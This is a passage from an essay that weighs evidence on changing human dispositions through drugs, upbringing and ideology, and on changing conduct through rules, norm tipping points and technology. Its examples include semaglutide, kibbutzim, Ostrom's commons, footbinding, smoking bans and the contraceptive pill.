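The longest-lasting result comes from 75 volunteers who combined psilocybin with meditation and other spiritual practices. *Evaluating the Potential Use of Serotonergic Psychedelics in Autism Spectrum Disorder* reports that, six months later, those on high doses still scored higher for altruism and positive social effects than those on a very low dose. But the volunteers rated themselves, most people can tell whether they have had a strong dose of psilocybin, and everyone in the trial had signed up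 for a spiritual programme. *Examining Psychedelic-Induced Changes in Social Functioning and Connectedness* calls the findings on moral reasoning and helpful behaviour "strongly mixed", which seems fair.

### A drug that did change a disposition

Appetite is also a disposition, and doctors spent decades trying to change it with advice. Look AHEAD, an American trial in 5,145 people with type 2 diabetes, shows roughly how much intensive advice can do. One group had frequent counselling, a restricted diet and an exercise plan. They lost an average of 8.6% of their weight in the first year, and after almost ten years they were 6% below their starting weight, compared with 3.5% in a group that got much less support.

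Semaglutide imitates GLP-1, a hormone that the gut releases after meals and that makes people feel full. In its main weight-loss trial, published in 2021, 1,961 people without diabetes received lifestyle advice and a weekly injection of either semaglutide or a placebo. After 68 weeks, those on semaglutide had lost 14.9% of their weight and those on the placebo 2.4%. An earlier experiment with 30 volunteers suggests that the drug changes what people want and doesn't simply strengthen their willpower. When offered as much food as they liked, people on semaglutide ate 24% less. They also had fewer cravings, and fatty food appealed to them less.

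Semaglutide blurs the contrast between engineering and changing human nature, because engineers used it to change a piece of human nature. It also has most of what Weinberg looked for in a technical fix. Patients don't have to reform themselves before they start, and weighing them shows whether the drug has worked. But a one-off decision to take it isn't enough. A year after people in the 2021 trial stopped both the injections and the advice, they had regained two-thirds of the weight they had lost. In Kiley and Vaisey's terms, the baseline had hardly moved and the drug had been holding people away from it.

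Semaglutide shows that a drug can change a strong, evolved desire in millions of people, so we can't rule out a drug that does the same for selfishness. But biologists already knew of a hormone that reduces appetite, and nobody has found one that reliably increases concern for strangers. Patients also want the effect of drugs like semaglutide for themselves. In a late 2025 poll by the health-policy organisation KFF, about one in eight American adults was taking one, many at considerable expense. A drug for altruism would mainly benefit people other than the user.

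The table compares the methods on what matters for a planetary problem.

| Method | Size of change | Duration | Did conduct change? | Reach and consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 0.37 SD, mainly in emotional stability | Beyond the end of treatment | Studies measured traits | Patients who want help |
| Chosen change | About 0.5 SD, before to after | At least three months | Yes, according to friends | Volunteers, who pick the trait |
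| Chatbot | 0.5 to 1.2 points out of 9 | Two weeks, in part | Not measured | Potentially vast, but covert |
| Oxytocin | None in general, 15% in distrustful men | One session | Yes, in a game | Volunteers |
| Citalopram | Price of harming others up by two-thirds | One session | Yes, in a laboratory | Volunteers |
| Psilocybin | 0.66 SD on one measure of empathy | Two weeks | Not in moral decisions | Volunteers, under supervision |
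| Semaglutide | 15% of body weight | While injections continue | Yes, people ate less | Millions, by choice |

Of these methods, the chatbot and semaglutide can reach the most people, but the chatbot has not yet been shown to change behavior, and semaglutide has nothing to do with morality. The supply of volunteers limits how many people the other methods can reach.

### The new Soviet man

Governments can also try to change the character of people who have not volunteered. The Soviet Union tried for some seventy years to produce a new kind of person, who would work for the common good without needing private profit. Leon Trotsky predicted in 1924 that the average human being would rise to the level of Aristotle, Goethe or Marx. The state took over land and industry, closed most churches and enrolled children in the Pioneers, a youth organisation with its own oaths and rituals. Newspapers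 celebrated model workers such as Alexei Stakhanov, a miner credited with cutting fourteen times his quota of coal in one shift, though he had helpers. In 1961 the Communist Party issued a moral code that included the motto "one for all and all for one".

Behavior changed a great deal under Soviet rule. Nearly everyone learned to read, most women took paid jobs, and few people went to church. Religious belief changed less. Twenty years after the revolution and in the middle of Stalin's terror, about 57% of people aged 16 and over still declared themselves believers in the 1937 census, whose results the government suppressed.

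Self-interest survived as well. Families on collective farms could keep small private plots, which covered about 3% of the sown land and supplied roughly a quarter of the country's farm output. These figures overstate the difference in effort between private and collective land, because families used their plots for valuable produce such as eggs, milk and vegetables, and often took animal feed from the collective farm. Still, the gap is hard to explain if families were indifferent to private gain. In 1990 the economists Robert Shiller, Maxim Boycko and Vladimir Korobov telephoned people in Moscow and New York to ask about fair prices, inequality and incentives, and found that people in the two cities held similar views.

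When the pressure ended, some old attitudes came back quickly. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Russians who called themselves Orthodox Christians rose from 31% in 1991 to 72% in 2008. But the share who went to church at least once a month, a habit that used to go with that identity, rose only from 2% to 7%.

Communism did change some values. Germany is a good test because the border of 1949 divided people who had lived in one country. Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln found that after reunification East Germans wanted the state to do more for people than West Germans did, and that the difference was largest among older people, who had lived under communism the longest. They expected the difference to disappear within one or two generations. Four decades of schooling, propaganda and daily life under different institutions changed what people expected from the state,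 but we can infer little from this about what they would give up for others. The Soviet bloc achieved this change with censorship, prison camps and closed borders, which no defender of moral improvement would accept today.

### Children of the kibbutz

The kibbutz was a gentler attempt to change character, since people could leave, and it is about as close as history comes to a twenty-year trial of upbringing. In these Israeli farming communities, which began in 1910, members owned everything in common and received the same whatever job they did. In most of them, children lived from infancy in a separate children's house with trained carers and children their own age, and spent a few hours with their parents in the late afternoon. The founders hoped to raise people who were loyal to the group and to free women from housework.

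Communal sleeping was the first arrangement to fail. Many women who had grown up in children's houses wanted their own children at home at night, and by the late 1990s the kibbutzim had abandoned the practice. There was some evidence to support the parents, from a 1994 study of only 48 kibbutz infants. The psychologist Abraham Sagi and his colleagues reported that 80% of the infants who slept at home were securely attached to their mothers, compared with 48% of those who slept in the children's house. Women had also drifted back into child care, cooking and laundry, though they now did this work for the whole community.

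Equal pay lasted longer, holding for most of the century without police to enforce it. After a debt crisis in the 1980s, however, most kibbutzim began to pay members according to the market value of their work. The economist Ran Abramitzky found that better-educated and more skilled members were the most likely to leave, and that richer kibbutzim, where an equal share was worth more, kept equality longer. Both findings suggest that members still compared what they contributed with what they received.

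Even at its height in the late 1940s, the movement included only around 7% of the country's Jewish population. The founders chose this life because of their ideals, so their success is little evidence of how it would affect people who had not chosen it.

Bradley Ruffle and Richard Sosis later tested whether kibbutz life had made members more cooperative in general. They paired people anonymously and let each take money from a shared pot, where any money left behind grew. Kibbutz members took less when their partner came from their own kibbutz. When their partner came from a city, they were no more cooperative than city residents were with each other.

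## Can norms and laws change conduct while human nature stays the same?

Cooperation within the kibbutz seems to have owed more to the group and its rules than to unusually generous members. A reformer might conclude that ordinary people need better rules more than better character.

### Ten selfish people and a fine

Suppose ten people can each pay 10 into a shared project. Every payment of 10 produces 20, which all ten share equally, including anyone who paid nothing. Someone who pays gets back only 2 from their own payment, so they lose 8, while the group gains 10. The table shows the outcome for one of the ten.

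| | Nobody else pays | The nine others pay |
|---|---|---|
| Pays | −8 | +10 |
| Doesn't pay, no fine | 0 | +18 |
| Doesn't pay, fine of 9 | −9 | +9 |

Without a fine, keeping the money is better by 8 whatever the others do, so ten selfish people all keep it and gain nothing. A fine of 9 for keeping the money makes contributing better by 1. All ten then contribute and each gains 10, though they are as selfish as before, and nobody is fined. They would vote for the fine unanimously, because it raises each person's gain from 0 to 10.

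The example assumes that the organisers catch everyone who doesn't pay. If they catch only a quarter, the fine has to exceed 32 before a selfish person will pay.

### Hardin's case against technology and conscience

The biologist Garrett Hardin described the same trap in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). Each herdsman keeps all the profit from an extra cow but bears only a fraction of the damage to the shared pasture. Hardin was mainly concerned with population growth. He said it had no technical solution, meaning that no advance in natural science would solve it while people's values stayed much the same. Better wheat would only postpone the problem, because a finite planet can feed only a finite number of people.

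Hardin was just as dismissive of appeals to conscience. He argued that if a campaign asks people to have fewer children, those who listen will leave fewer descendants than those who don't. If children inherit the tendency to listen, it will become rarer over the generations. He also thought that such appeals carry two messages. The open one is that others will condemn a man if he ignores the request, and the implied one is that they will think him a simpleton if he complies while everyone else carries on. He wanted instead coercion that the public had agreed to, such as taxes and parking fines.

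Hardin's argument about inheritance has held up poorly. Women had an average of about five children when he wrote and have fewer than 2.3 now. That decline was far too fast for inheritance to matter much, and most of it happened without coercion and with the help of modern contraceptives. His point about simpletons has held up better, since most people are willing to do their share but not to be the only ones doing it.

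Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Commons* (1999), objected that Hardin had left out a class of solutions by offering only state control or private ownership. They cite a satellite comparison of grassland where Russia, China and Mongolia meet. About three-quarters of the Russian pasture had degraded under state collectives, and over a third of the Chinese pasture had degraded under collectives and later private plots. In Mongolia, where herders still moved their animals between shared seasonal pastures, a tenth had degraded. The three areas may differ in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best. But Hardin conceded in 1998 that he should have written about "unmanaged" commons.

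### Villages that made their own rules

The Swiss village of Törbel, which has about 600 people, has governed its summer pastures by written rules since 1483, according to *Unequal Commoners* by Robert Netting, an anthropologist who did fieldwork there. Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) uses Netting's work to explain how the rules operate. Since 1517, nobody has been allowed to send more cows up the mountain than they can feed through the winter. Cheating is hard to hide because the herdsmen count each family's cows on arrival to work out its share of the summer's cheese. The official who enforces the rule keeps half of the fines, so he has a personal incentive to do a job that benefits everyone.

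The village shares out timber just as carefully. A forester marks the trees that are ready to cut. The households fell them together, pile the logs into roughly equal stacks, then draw lots for the stacks, so nobody gains by making one stack better than the others.

These rules wouldn't work on completely selfish people, though they don't require villagers to love their neighbours. In the long-lived systems that Ostrom studied, the fines were rarely more than a small fraction of what a cheat could gain, so selfish people would simply pay them. Ostrom and her colleagues explain the high compliance by dividing the users of a shared resource into four types. Some always free-ride, some cooperate once they are sure that others won't exploit them, some cooperate first and hope others will follow, and perhaps a few are real altruists. A small fine and a visible check may be enough to reassure the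 second type. So the rules depend on a willingness to cooperate that many people already have.

Laboratory experiments support this. Ostrom (2009), in *Beyond Markets and States*, describes an experiment in which eight people divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource whose returns fell as they used it more. The group would have earned most by putting 36 tokens into the shared resource, while theory predicted that selfish players would put in 64. Players who could not communicate put in even more. Ostrom reports that players overused the resource less when they could talk, although nobody could enforce a promise.

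Engineers can damage such arrangements, as they did with irrigation in Nepal. Farmers there built canals with dams of mud, stone and branches, and the government replaced some of the dams with concrete and steel. Ostrom and colleagues report that land at the far end of the canal, where water is scarcest, produced 2.4 full crops a year under 97 farmer-run systems and 1.8 under 21 government ones. One modern scheme, Chiregad, replaced five farmer-run systems and never reliably supplied more than two of the villages. Its designers had studied the terrain but not the farmers' rules. Ostrom suggested elsewhere that farmers near a flimsy dam leave water for those downstream because they need downstream farmers' help with repairs, a need that a permanent dam removes.

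Ostrom first tried to find the specific rules that make such systems succeed, and gave up because there were too many. Her team recorded 27 kinds of rule about who may use a resource and 112 about how they may use it. What the long-lived systems shared was more general, and she called these shared features design principles:

- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and people who benefit more contribute more.
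- Most users have a say in changing the rules.
- Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government recognises the users' right to make rules.
- Large systems consist of smaller ones nested inside them.

A review of about 100 later studies found that two-thirds supported the principles. These are case studies, though, and villagers who already trust one another may be better at both making rules and looking after a pasture.

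### From the village to the planet

If the project had a billion participants instead of ten, someone who paid 10 would get almost nothing back from their own payment, so they would lose almost 10 instead of 8. A fine of 11 would still be enough to make a selfish person pay. The incentive needed on a planetary scale is therefore hardly any larger than in a village, but finding someone with the power to impose it is much harder.

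Ostrom and colleagues point out that a treaty binds only the governments that agree to it, which lets each of them hold out for special treatment. In the example, this would mean that the fine needed the consent of each person who didn't want to pay. Törbel can also refuse grazing rights to an outsider who buys land there, but nobody can shut a country out of the atmosphere. Villagers who ruined their pasture could move, while people who ruin the atmosphere have nowhere else to go. Treaty members can put some pressure on nonmembers by restricting trade with them, as the Montreal Protocol did to protect the ozone layer.

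Satellites can now detect large methane leaks, which makes monitoring easier, but this technology does not give anyone the authority to punish the polluter. In *The Challenge of Climate Change*, Ostrom argued that cities, regions and countries should act without waiting for a global agreement, because nobody yet knows which combinations of measures work best, and because an agreement without local backing might fail anyway. Her first reason is convincing, but a city that cuts its emissions gets very little of the climate benefit, so local action will probably go furthest where it also brings cleaner air or cheaper energy.

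### How a norm can flip

Neighbours, relatives and prospective in-laws punish people who break norms, so norms need no central authority. This punishment can keep a harmful custom going for centuries or end one quickly.

For about a thousand years, Chinese mothers folded their young daughters' toes under the sole and bandaged the foot tightly, which crippled them for life. An imperial ban in 1665 failed completely despite severe penalties, and a second ban failed in 1847. Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, argues that the marriage market trapped families, because even parents who thought footbinding was pointless feared that nobody would marry a daughter with natural feet.

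In 1874 a group of missionaries had their converts pledge not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise meant that daughters with unbound feet would have men to marry. Other societies copied the pledge, and one eventually had 300,000 members. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. These dates presumably refer to when the girls were born, since the damage to adult women's feet was permanent.

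Mackie explains the change with a diagram by the economist Thomas Schelling, and invented figures make it easier to follow. Imagine a hundred families whose children marry each other. Bound feet are partly a status symbol, so they are worth more when fewer girls have them. If *n* families have stopped binding, then for a typical family:

value of binding = 0.4*n*

value of natural feet = *n* − 30

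If a family stops binding feet alone, its payoff falls from 0 to about −30. If more than 30 families stop together, they are better off than when everyone was binding. But until the number reaches 50, each of them could do better by going back to binding, so they need a pledge to keep them from doing so. Suppose a campaign then persuades everyone to value binding 10 less and natural feet 10 more. The tipping point falls from 50 families to 17. The 30 or so families that have already pledged exceed that number, so the rest stop binding out of self-interest.

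A rival explanation is that factories did most to end footbinding. The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates interviewed nearly 1,800 elderly women and concluded, as CNN (2017) reported, that footbinding kept small girls sitting still to spin yarn and declined when cheap factory cloth made their work worthless. *Economic correlates of footbinding*, which draws on surveys of 7,683 women in 12 inland provinces, found that girls who did handicraft work were more likely to have bound feet, and that whether they had heard of a ban made no difference. It also found that binding did little for most women's marriage prospects, although they continued to believe it helped. This is hard to reconcile with Mackie's account, in which the practice ends when expectations about marriage change.

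Both explanations may be right about different places. The surveys include few women from the elite and none from the coastal cities, where reformers were most active and footbinding ended decades earlier. But if factory cloth was the main reason footbinding ended in the countryside, where most Chinese people lived, then the best-known success of a norm campaign was partly due to spinning machines.

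Mackie predicted in 1996 that pledges could also end female genital cutting in Africa. Two years later, he learned that villages in Senegal had invented the same method without having heard of the theory. But in 2015 Charles Efferson, Sonja Vogt and colleagues found that in Sudan, families who cut their daughters often lived beside families who didn't, which shouldn't happen if everyone has to do what the neighbours do. And in Senegal as a whole, the practice has declined only slowly.

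### How large a minority?

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested how many committed people it takes to overturn a convention. According to Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, the researchers formed ten groups of 20 people, who met in pairs and earned money if they gave a pictured face the same name. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers sent in confederates who always used a different one. The confederates made up between 15% and 35% of a group, and the tipping point was about 25%, as a mathematical model had predicted.

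Campaigners like to cite that figure, but it is not fixed. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) gives a range of 3.5% to 40% across studies. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) puts the usual range at 20–30% but adds that it depends on who meets whom and how much people remember. Participants in Centola's experiment didn't care what the face was called and had no reason to defend the old name, whereas oil producers and commuters have more at stake.

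In the experiments in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020), participants had to weigh the benefit of a new norm against the penalty for standing out. In 96% of cases, the paper's threshold model correctly predicted whether a group would abandon a harmful norm. Many groups kept the harmful norm even when players chose the penalties for nonconformity themselves, because they set them too high. Making sure that everyone understood the benefits of changing helped most.

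Attitudes to homosexuality are the best recent example outside the laboratory. Figueroa and Fouka (2023) report in *Structural Transformation and Value Change* that 20% of Americans approved of same-sex relations in 1990 and 60% in 2020. Approval rose by about 1.3 percentage points a year, nearly twice as fast as in the earlier hypothetical example of generational replacement, so many individuals probably changed their minds. As more gay people came out, it became safer for others to do so, and more Americans found that they already knew and liked someone gay.

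A change in the law can alter people's perception of a norm without altering their own attitudes. Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck surveyed Americans before and after the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015. After the ruling, people thought other Americans were more supportive, but their own opinions had not changed. Most heterosexual people give up nothing by approving of same-sex marriage, so this is weak evidence about how quickly people would accept a norm that made them fly less or pay more for heating.

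### Smoking

Quitting smoking is harder than changing an opinion, yet the share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42% in 1965 to around one in ten now. Nicotine is as addictive as ever, so the decline came from changes in smokers' environment.

The decline in American smoking started with information, when the US Surgeon General's report of 1964 linked smoking to lung cancer. Congress then banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from 1971, and governments raised taxes. In rich countries, a 10% rise in price typically reduces consumption by about 4%. At that rate, tripling the price would cut consumption by only about a third, though the effect may be larger in the long run. The share of Americans who smoke has fallen by about three-quarters, so taxes cannot be the whole explanation.

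Evidence on the harm from second-hand smoke grew during the 1980s and gave non-smokers a reason to object, and bans in workplaces and restaurants gave them legal backing. Each ban also made smoking less normal, because people had to leave the room to do it. Ireland banned smoking in pubs in March 2004. Geoffrey Fong and colleagues interviewed the same Irish smokers before and after the ban, and found that support for a total ban in pubs had risen from 13% to 46%. Smokers were the people the ban inconvenienced most, and many supported it only after they had lived with it.

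Technical fixes have a mixed record in reducing smoking. Filters and "light" cigarettes did little good, because smokers drew on them harder. Nicotine patches and e-cigarettes have helped some people quit. We can't say how much of the decline in smoking each measure caused, because taxes, bans and disapproval grew together and made one another easier. They changed behaviour far more than the household climate programmes did, but they took about 60 years, and over a billion people worldwide still use tobacco.

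### Underestimating other people

If most people will do their part only when others do theirs, their beliefs about others matter. Peter Andre and colleagues (2024) used surveys of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries for *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*. When asked whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, 69% of people said yes. But when asked how many of their compatriots would say yes, people guessed 43% on average, and the average guess was too low in every country.

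This looks like the kind of trap that Mackie describes, except that the support already exists and people only have to learn about it. Telling them should be far easier than changing anyone's values. In an earlier American experiment by the same team, telling people the true figures increased their donations to a climate charity and their support for climate policies.

There are two reasons for caution. First, people can tell an interviewer they would give up 1% of their income without having to do it, so those who guessed 43% may have been estimating what their neighbours would really do, and they might not be far wrong. Second, correcting such guesses seems to have modest effects on a larger scale. In the 63-country climate experiment, a message telling people how many of their compatriots saw climate change as an emergency did not rank first on any outcome.

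### Does persuasion get in the way of laws?

Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, behavioural scientists who had worked on nudges, argued in *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022) that their field had gone wrong. Researchers who take the i-frame look for weaknesses in individuals and try to help them choose better within the existing rules, while those who take the s-frame try to change the system of rules. Chater and Loewenstein think that attention to the i-frame has drawn support away from changing the system, and that companies encourage this because it protects them from regulation. They give the example of the oil company BP, which popularised the idea of a personal carbon footprint.

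Loewenstein, David Hagmann and Emily Ho had already tested part of this in experiments published in 2019. People were less likely to support a carbon tax if they could also choose a nudge that signed households up for green electricity by default. The nudge seems to have given them false hope of solving the problem cheaply. When the researchers explained how little it would achieve, support for the tax recovered.

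Critics such as Cass Sunstein, who helped to popularise nudges, replied that governments can do both and often do. A nudge may also be the only option where no law could pass. The evidence is mixed on whether focusing on people's own behaviour crowds out their support for policy. Gregg Sparkman, Shahzeen Attari and Elke Weber (2021) found that it rarely reduced support for climate policy and sometimes increased it.

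Nobody seems to have identified a major law that failed because of a nudge, so the claim about public support is still unproven. Chater and Loewenstein also complain that researchers and officials have limited time and spent too much of it on small interventions. That complaint is easier to accept, given how little the household trials achieved, and it is also a reason to aim persuasion at votes and campaigns.

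### How many minds does a law need to change?

Laws may change conduct without changing human nature, but in a democracy they need voters' support. If voters must first become less selfish, passing these laws still depends on changing people, though it means changing how they vote rather than how they behave at home.

In the example of the ten people, no attitudes had to change, because the fine made every voter better off. When much of the benefit goes to foreigners or future generations, voters need some concern for others. Even then, persuading voters can achieve far more than persuading consumers. Suppose 47% of voters support a charge that would cut everyone's driving by 20%. A campaign that wins over another 4% of voters gets the charge passed. If it had instead persuaded 4% of drivers to drive 20% less, total driving would have fallen by only 0.8%. But if support had started at 30%,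 winning over another 4% of voters would not have passed the charge, and driving would not have fallen.

Stockholm's experience suggests that much of the support for a law can also come after it takes effect, as it did among Irish smokers. Only about a third of residents supported a charge for driving into the city centre before a trial began in January 2006. The trial took place because the small Green Party had demanded it in return for backing the national government. Traffic across the boundary fell by about 20%, a far larger effect than Stuttgart's appeals had. That September, 53% of the city's voters chose to keep the charge, and support later rose to about 70%.

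Courts can move even further ahead of public opinion. When the US Supreme Court struck down the remaining bans on interracial marriage in 1967, only about a fifth of Americans approved of such marriages. But the ruling required little of anyone except the officials who issued marriage licences. The Chinese edict of 1665 against foot-binding tried to control what mothers did to their daughters at home, where the state could not enforce it.

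Support for a law when it passes doesn't guarantee that people will obey it either. In the United States, 46 of the 48 states approved the constitutional amendment that banned alcohol. Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991 that drinking fell to about 30% of its earlier level when Prohibition began in 1920, then climbed back to 60–70% within several years. Millions of people still wanted to drink, and many others were willing to sell to them. Voters repealed Prohibition in 1933.

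How much attitudes must change for a law to work therefore depends a great deal on whose conduct it restricts. Limits on car exhaust needed only a majority in Congress and compliance from a few manufacturers. A limit on how much meat people eat at home would need nearly every household to cooperate, and would probably have to wait until most of them agreed with it.

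## How does technology change moral beliefs and social roles?

Spinning machines may have done as much as the pledges to end footbinding, though nobody built them for that purpose. If inventions often change what people think is right, engineering and changing people are less distinct than Weinberg supposed. He wanted technology to spare people from having to change, but it may change them anyway, and not always for the better.

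Philosophers use the term "techno-moral change" for a change in moral beliefs or practices that a technology helps bring about. The term applies whether or not the new morality is better than the old.

### Six ways it could happen

Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, list six ways in which a technology can have this effect:

- It can add options. A mechanical ventilator can keep a patient's heart beating after the brain has stopped working, so doctors had to decide whether they could take organs from such a patient.
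- It can change what a decision costs. Someone who insults a neighbour face to face risks retaliation, but an anonymous commenter online risks very little, and many commenters drop the norm of politeness.
- It can enable new relationships. People who can travel to distant places, or talk to those who live there, may start to think they owe something to strangers they would once never have met.
- It can shift burdens and expectations. Washing machines and ready meals made it easier for women to take paid jobs, and other people then began to expect them to.
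- It can shift power. Once American car buyers could compare prices online and end a negotiation by hanging up the phone, the sociologist Stephen Barley found that salespeople bargained more honestly.
- It can change perception. An ultrasound scan shows parents a separate figure and measures its health, so they may come to see the fetus as a patient.

Dave was describing the effect on costs when he wrote about cheap Samaritans, but a device can equally make it easier to do wrong. The other effects can also work in opposite directions. Some historians think washing machines kept women at home, because families began to expect cleaner clothes and women did more washing. Ultrasound probably strengthens the convictions of parents who already regard a fetus as a child, while others may see it as a patient whose suffering they could prevent by abortion. The list therefore suggests where to look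 for moral change but doesn't predict its direction. Danaher and Sætra don't claim that the list is complete or that any mechanism matters more than the others.

A technology's effects can also spread in ways nobody planned. The economist Marina Adshade argues that contraception made it more acceptable to have a child outside marriage. People came to accept sex before marriage as contraception made it less risky. Some unmarried couples then used no contraception or a method that failed. As more unmarried women had babies, the stigma faded.

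### Deciding who is dead

Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink (2025) reply in *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* that this account leaves out the role of concepts. When a new device puts people in an unfamiliar situation, what they think they should do depends on the concepts they use to describe it.

The concept of brain death shows how technology can change moral beliefs. Before ventilators, a patient who stopped breathing soon lost their heartbeat, so doctors rarely had to ask which of the two mattered. By the 1960s, they had patients who seemed dead by one test and alive by another. Halsband (2025), in *Disruptive technologies, engineered concepts, and normative guidance*, describes how this disoriented clinicians and relatives. In 1968, a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that a patient whose brain had irreversibly stopped working should count as dead. Doctors who accepted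 this could switch off the ventilator without thinking of it as killing. Surgeons could remove organs while the heart was still supplying them with blood, without breaking the rule that removing organs must not cause the donor's death.

People could use ventilators without accepting the concept of brain death. Japan had them, but its law did not recognise brain death for transplants until 1997, and then only if donors had agreed in writing. Old concepts can also hold back change. People who assume that only humans can have moral rights, for example, may never seriously consider whether a robot could have them.

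A newer technique for preserving donated organs has reopened the argument about what counts as death. *The Moral Life of Organs in an Age of Technological Innovation* (2026), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, discusses donors whom doctors declare dead because their circulation has irreversibly stopped. Surgeons then use a machine to pump blood through part of the body again, which keeps the organs in better condition. But if a machine can restart the circulation, it is hard to say that the circulation had stopped irreversibly.

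### Pistols and the end of duelling

Hopster, Arora and colleagues (2022), in *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, start from large changes in a society's morals and ask what technology contributed. (The pork stands for meat substitutes, which may yet change how people treat animals.)

British gentlemen used to fight duels to defend their honour, but they had stopped by the mid-nineteenth century. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues that this was partly because tradesmen and businessmen had taken up duelling, so it no longer marked anyone out as a gentleman. Hopster and colleagues add that pistols made their duelling possible. Aristocrats learned to fence as boys and most other people did not, but a pistol took much less skill.

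The historian Robert Shoemaker has documented that duels became less deadly as pistols replaced swords during the eighteenth century. Early pistols often missed, and as they became more accurate, duellists stood further apart and discouraged the use of sights and rifled barrels. Few men carried pistols, so most had to go and fetch them, which gave them time to calm down and their friends time to step in.

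The claim that pistols helped to end duelling is conjecture, and Shoemaker himself rejects the theory behind it. In his London records for 1660–1724 and 1775–1800, the vast majority of duellists were gentlemen, although the share who were not rose. He thinks duelling declined because men came to admire gentleness and self-control, and could defend their reputations in court or in the newspapers instead. Duelling also ended at different times in different countries, and German officers fought with pistols until the First World War. Pistols may even have prolonged the custom by making it less dangerous.

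### The plough

The evidence on the plough is statistical and much stronger. In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup suggested that ploughs had pushed women out of farming and into the home. Where people farm with hoes and digging sticks, men and women share the work fairly evenly. Ploughing takes upper-body strength and is hard to combine with looking after small children, so men do most of it.

Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn tested this idea in 2013. Hopster and colleagues explain that the three economists found less equal attitudes to women today in places where people's ancestors used ploughs before industrialisation. Fewer women in those places have paid jobs, own firms or sit in parliament. The pattern remained after the economists allowed for income, religion, family structure and inheritance rules.

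Societies that already kept women at home may have been quicker to adopt the plough. To account for this, the economists compared places by how well their soil and climate suited crops that benefit from ploughing, such as wheat and barley, because attitudes toward women don't affect soil or climate. Places with more suitable land had less equal gender roles. But this method works only if the land affected women's roles only through the plough, and good wheat land may also have supported powerful landlords and armies.

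The economists also found that American-born daughters of immigrants were less likely to have a job if their parents came from a country with a tradition of ploughing, although ploughing did not affect the work available to them. Their families seem to have passed on a norm long after the original reason for it had disappeared.

The effects are fairly small, as one would expect after so many centuries. We also don't know how these societies treated women before they had ploughs, so the evidence supports the view that the plough made societies diverge, but cannot show that it overturned an earlier equality.

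### Measuring the effect of the pill

The contraceptive pill is a better test because it arrived recently enough for researchers to have detailed records. In the early 1970s, 29% of Americans saw nothing wrong with sex before marriage, and by the 2010s 55% did. Many people credit the pill with much of this change, but its effect is hard to isolate. It went on sale in the United States in 1960, around the time the women's movement revived, household appliances spread, and Congress passed laws against discrimination. Sexual norms had also loosened in the 1920s, before the pill existed.

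The Vietnam War gave economists a way to separate the pill's effects from those of other changes. Married women could get the pill almost at once, but in most states a single woman under 21 needed her parents' consent. The government was drafting 18-year-old men, who could not vote until they were 21. Anger about this led to a lower voting age in 1971, and many states also lowered the general age of adulthood to 18. As a side effect, 18-year-old women in those states could get the pill without their parents' consent. Some other states let doctors treat "mature minors" without it. A single woman of 18 could legally get the pill on her own in nine states in 1969 and in 30 by 1971.

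Researchers could therefore compare women of the same age in different states:

effect of access = change in states that allowed it − change over the same period in states that did not

Comparing states cancels out anything that affected the whole country equally, such as feminist books. The method fails if the states that changed their laws early were already changing in other ways. Bailey (2006), in *More Power to the Pill*, checked whether a state's characteristics in 1960, such as wages, education levels or ownership of washing machines, predicted how soon it gave young women access to the pill. Only the share of Catholics did, and states with more Catholics were slower.

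Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz had introduced this approach in 2002. They found that single women aged 17 to 19 were more than a third more likely to have taken the pill if they lived in a state with permissive laws. Early access also made female college graduates about two percentage points less likely to marry before 23, which would explain about a quarter of the fall in early marriage between graduates born in the 1940s and those born in the early 1950s. Goldin and Katz argued that women who could postpone marriage without giving up sex found it easier to train for long professional careers. Women's share of first-year law students rose from 10% in 1970 to 36% in 1980.

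Bailey studied women at all levels of education. About half of the mothers in her sample had their first child before they were 22. Her main estimate is that early access to the pill reduced this share by seven percentage points, though the data are consistent with anything from almost no effect to a fall of about 15 points. Women with early access were also about four points more likely to be in the labour force in their late twenties. They ended up with roughly as many children as other women, so the pill seems to have changed when they had children more than how many. As a check, she looked at women who had a baby before 22 despite early access, and in their late twenties they were no more likely to be working than other young mothers.

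### Was it abortion instead?

The economist Caitlin Myers at first believed these results. In an interview for Middlebury College, where she teaches, she said that while working on her own project, she could not find the pill's effects in the data, although she could easily see changes as states legalised abortion. She then read statutes and court rulings from the 1950s to the 1980s, and the resulting paper took her ten years.

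The laws are hard to date. Bailey held that Ohio gave young women access to the pill in 1965, while Goldin and Katz recorded that in 1971 they still had to wait until they were 21. The two studies' dates for California differ by four years. Myers (2012), in *Power of the pill or power of abortion*, also objected that earlier researchers had not properly accounted for abortion, which became available to young women at nearly the same time. Goldin, Katz and Bailey had all accounted for when abortion became legal. But legal abortion is of limited use to a 17-year-old who needs a parent's signature, so Myers also recorded when young single women could consent to it themselves.

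Myers (2017), in *The Power of Abortion Policy*, concluded that the pill had probably fuelled the sexual revolution, but that access to abortion, rather than the pill, allowed large numbers of women to delay marriage and motherhood. One of Goldin and Katz's own results fits this. When they controlled for each state's abortion rate, the pill's effect on early marriage halved and was no longer statistically significant, though it reappeared when they also allowed each state to follow its own trend.

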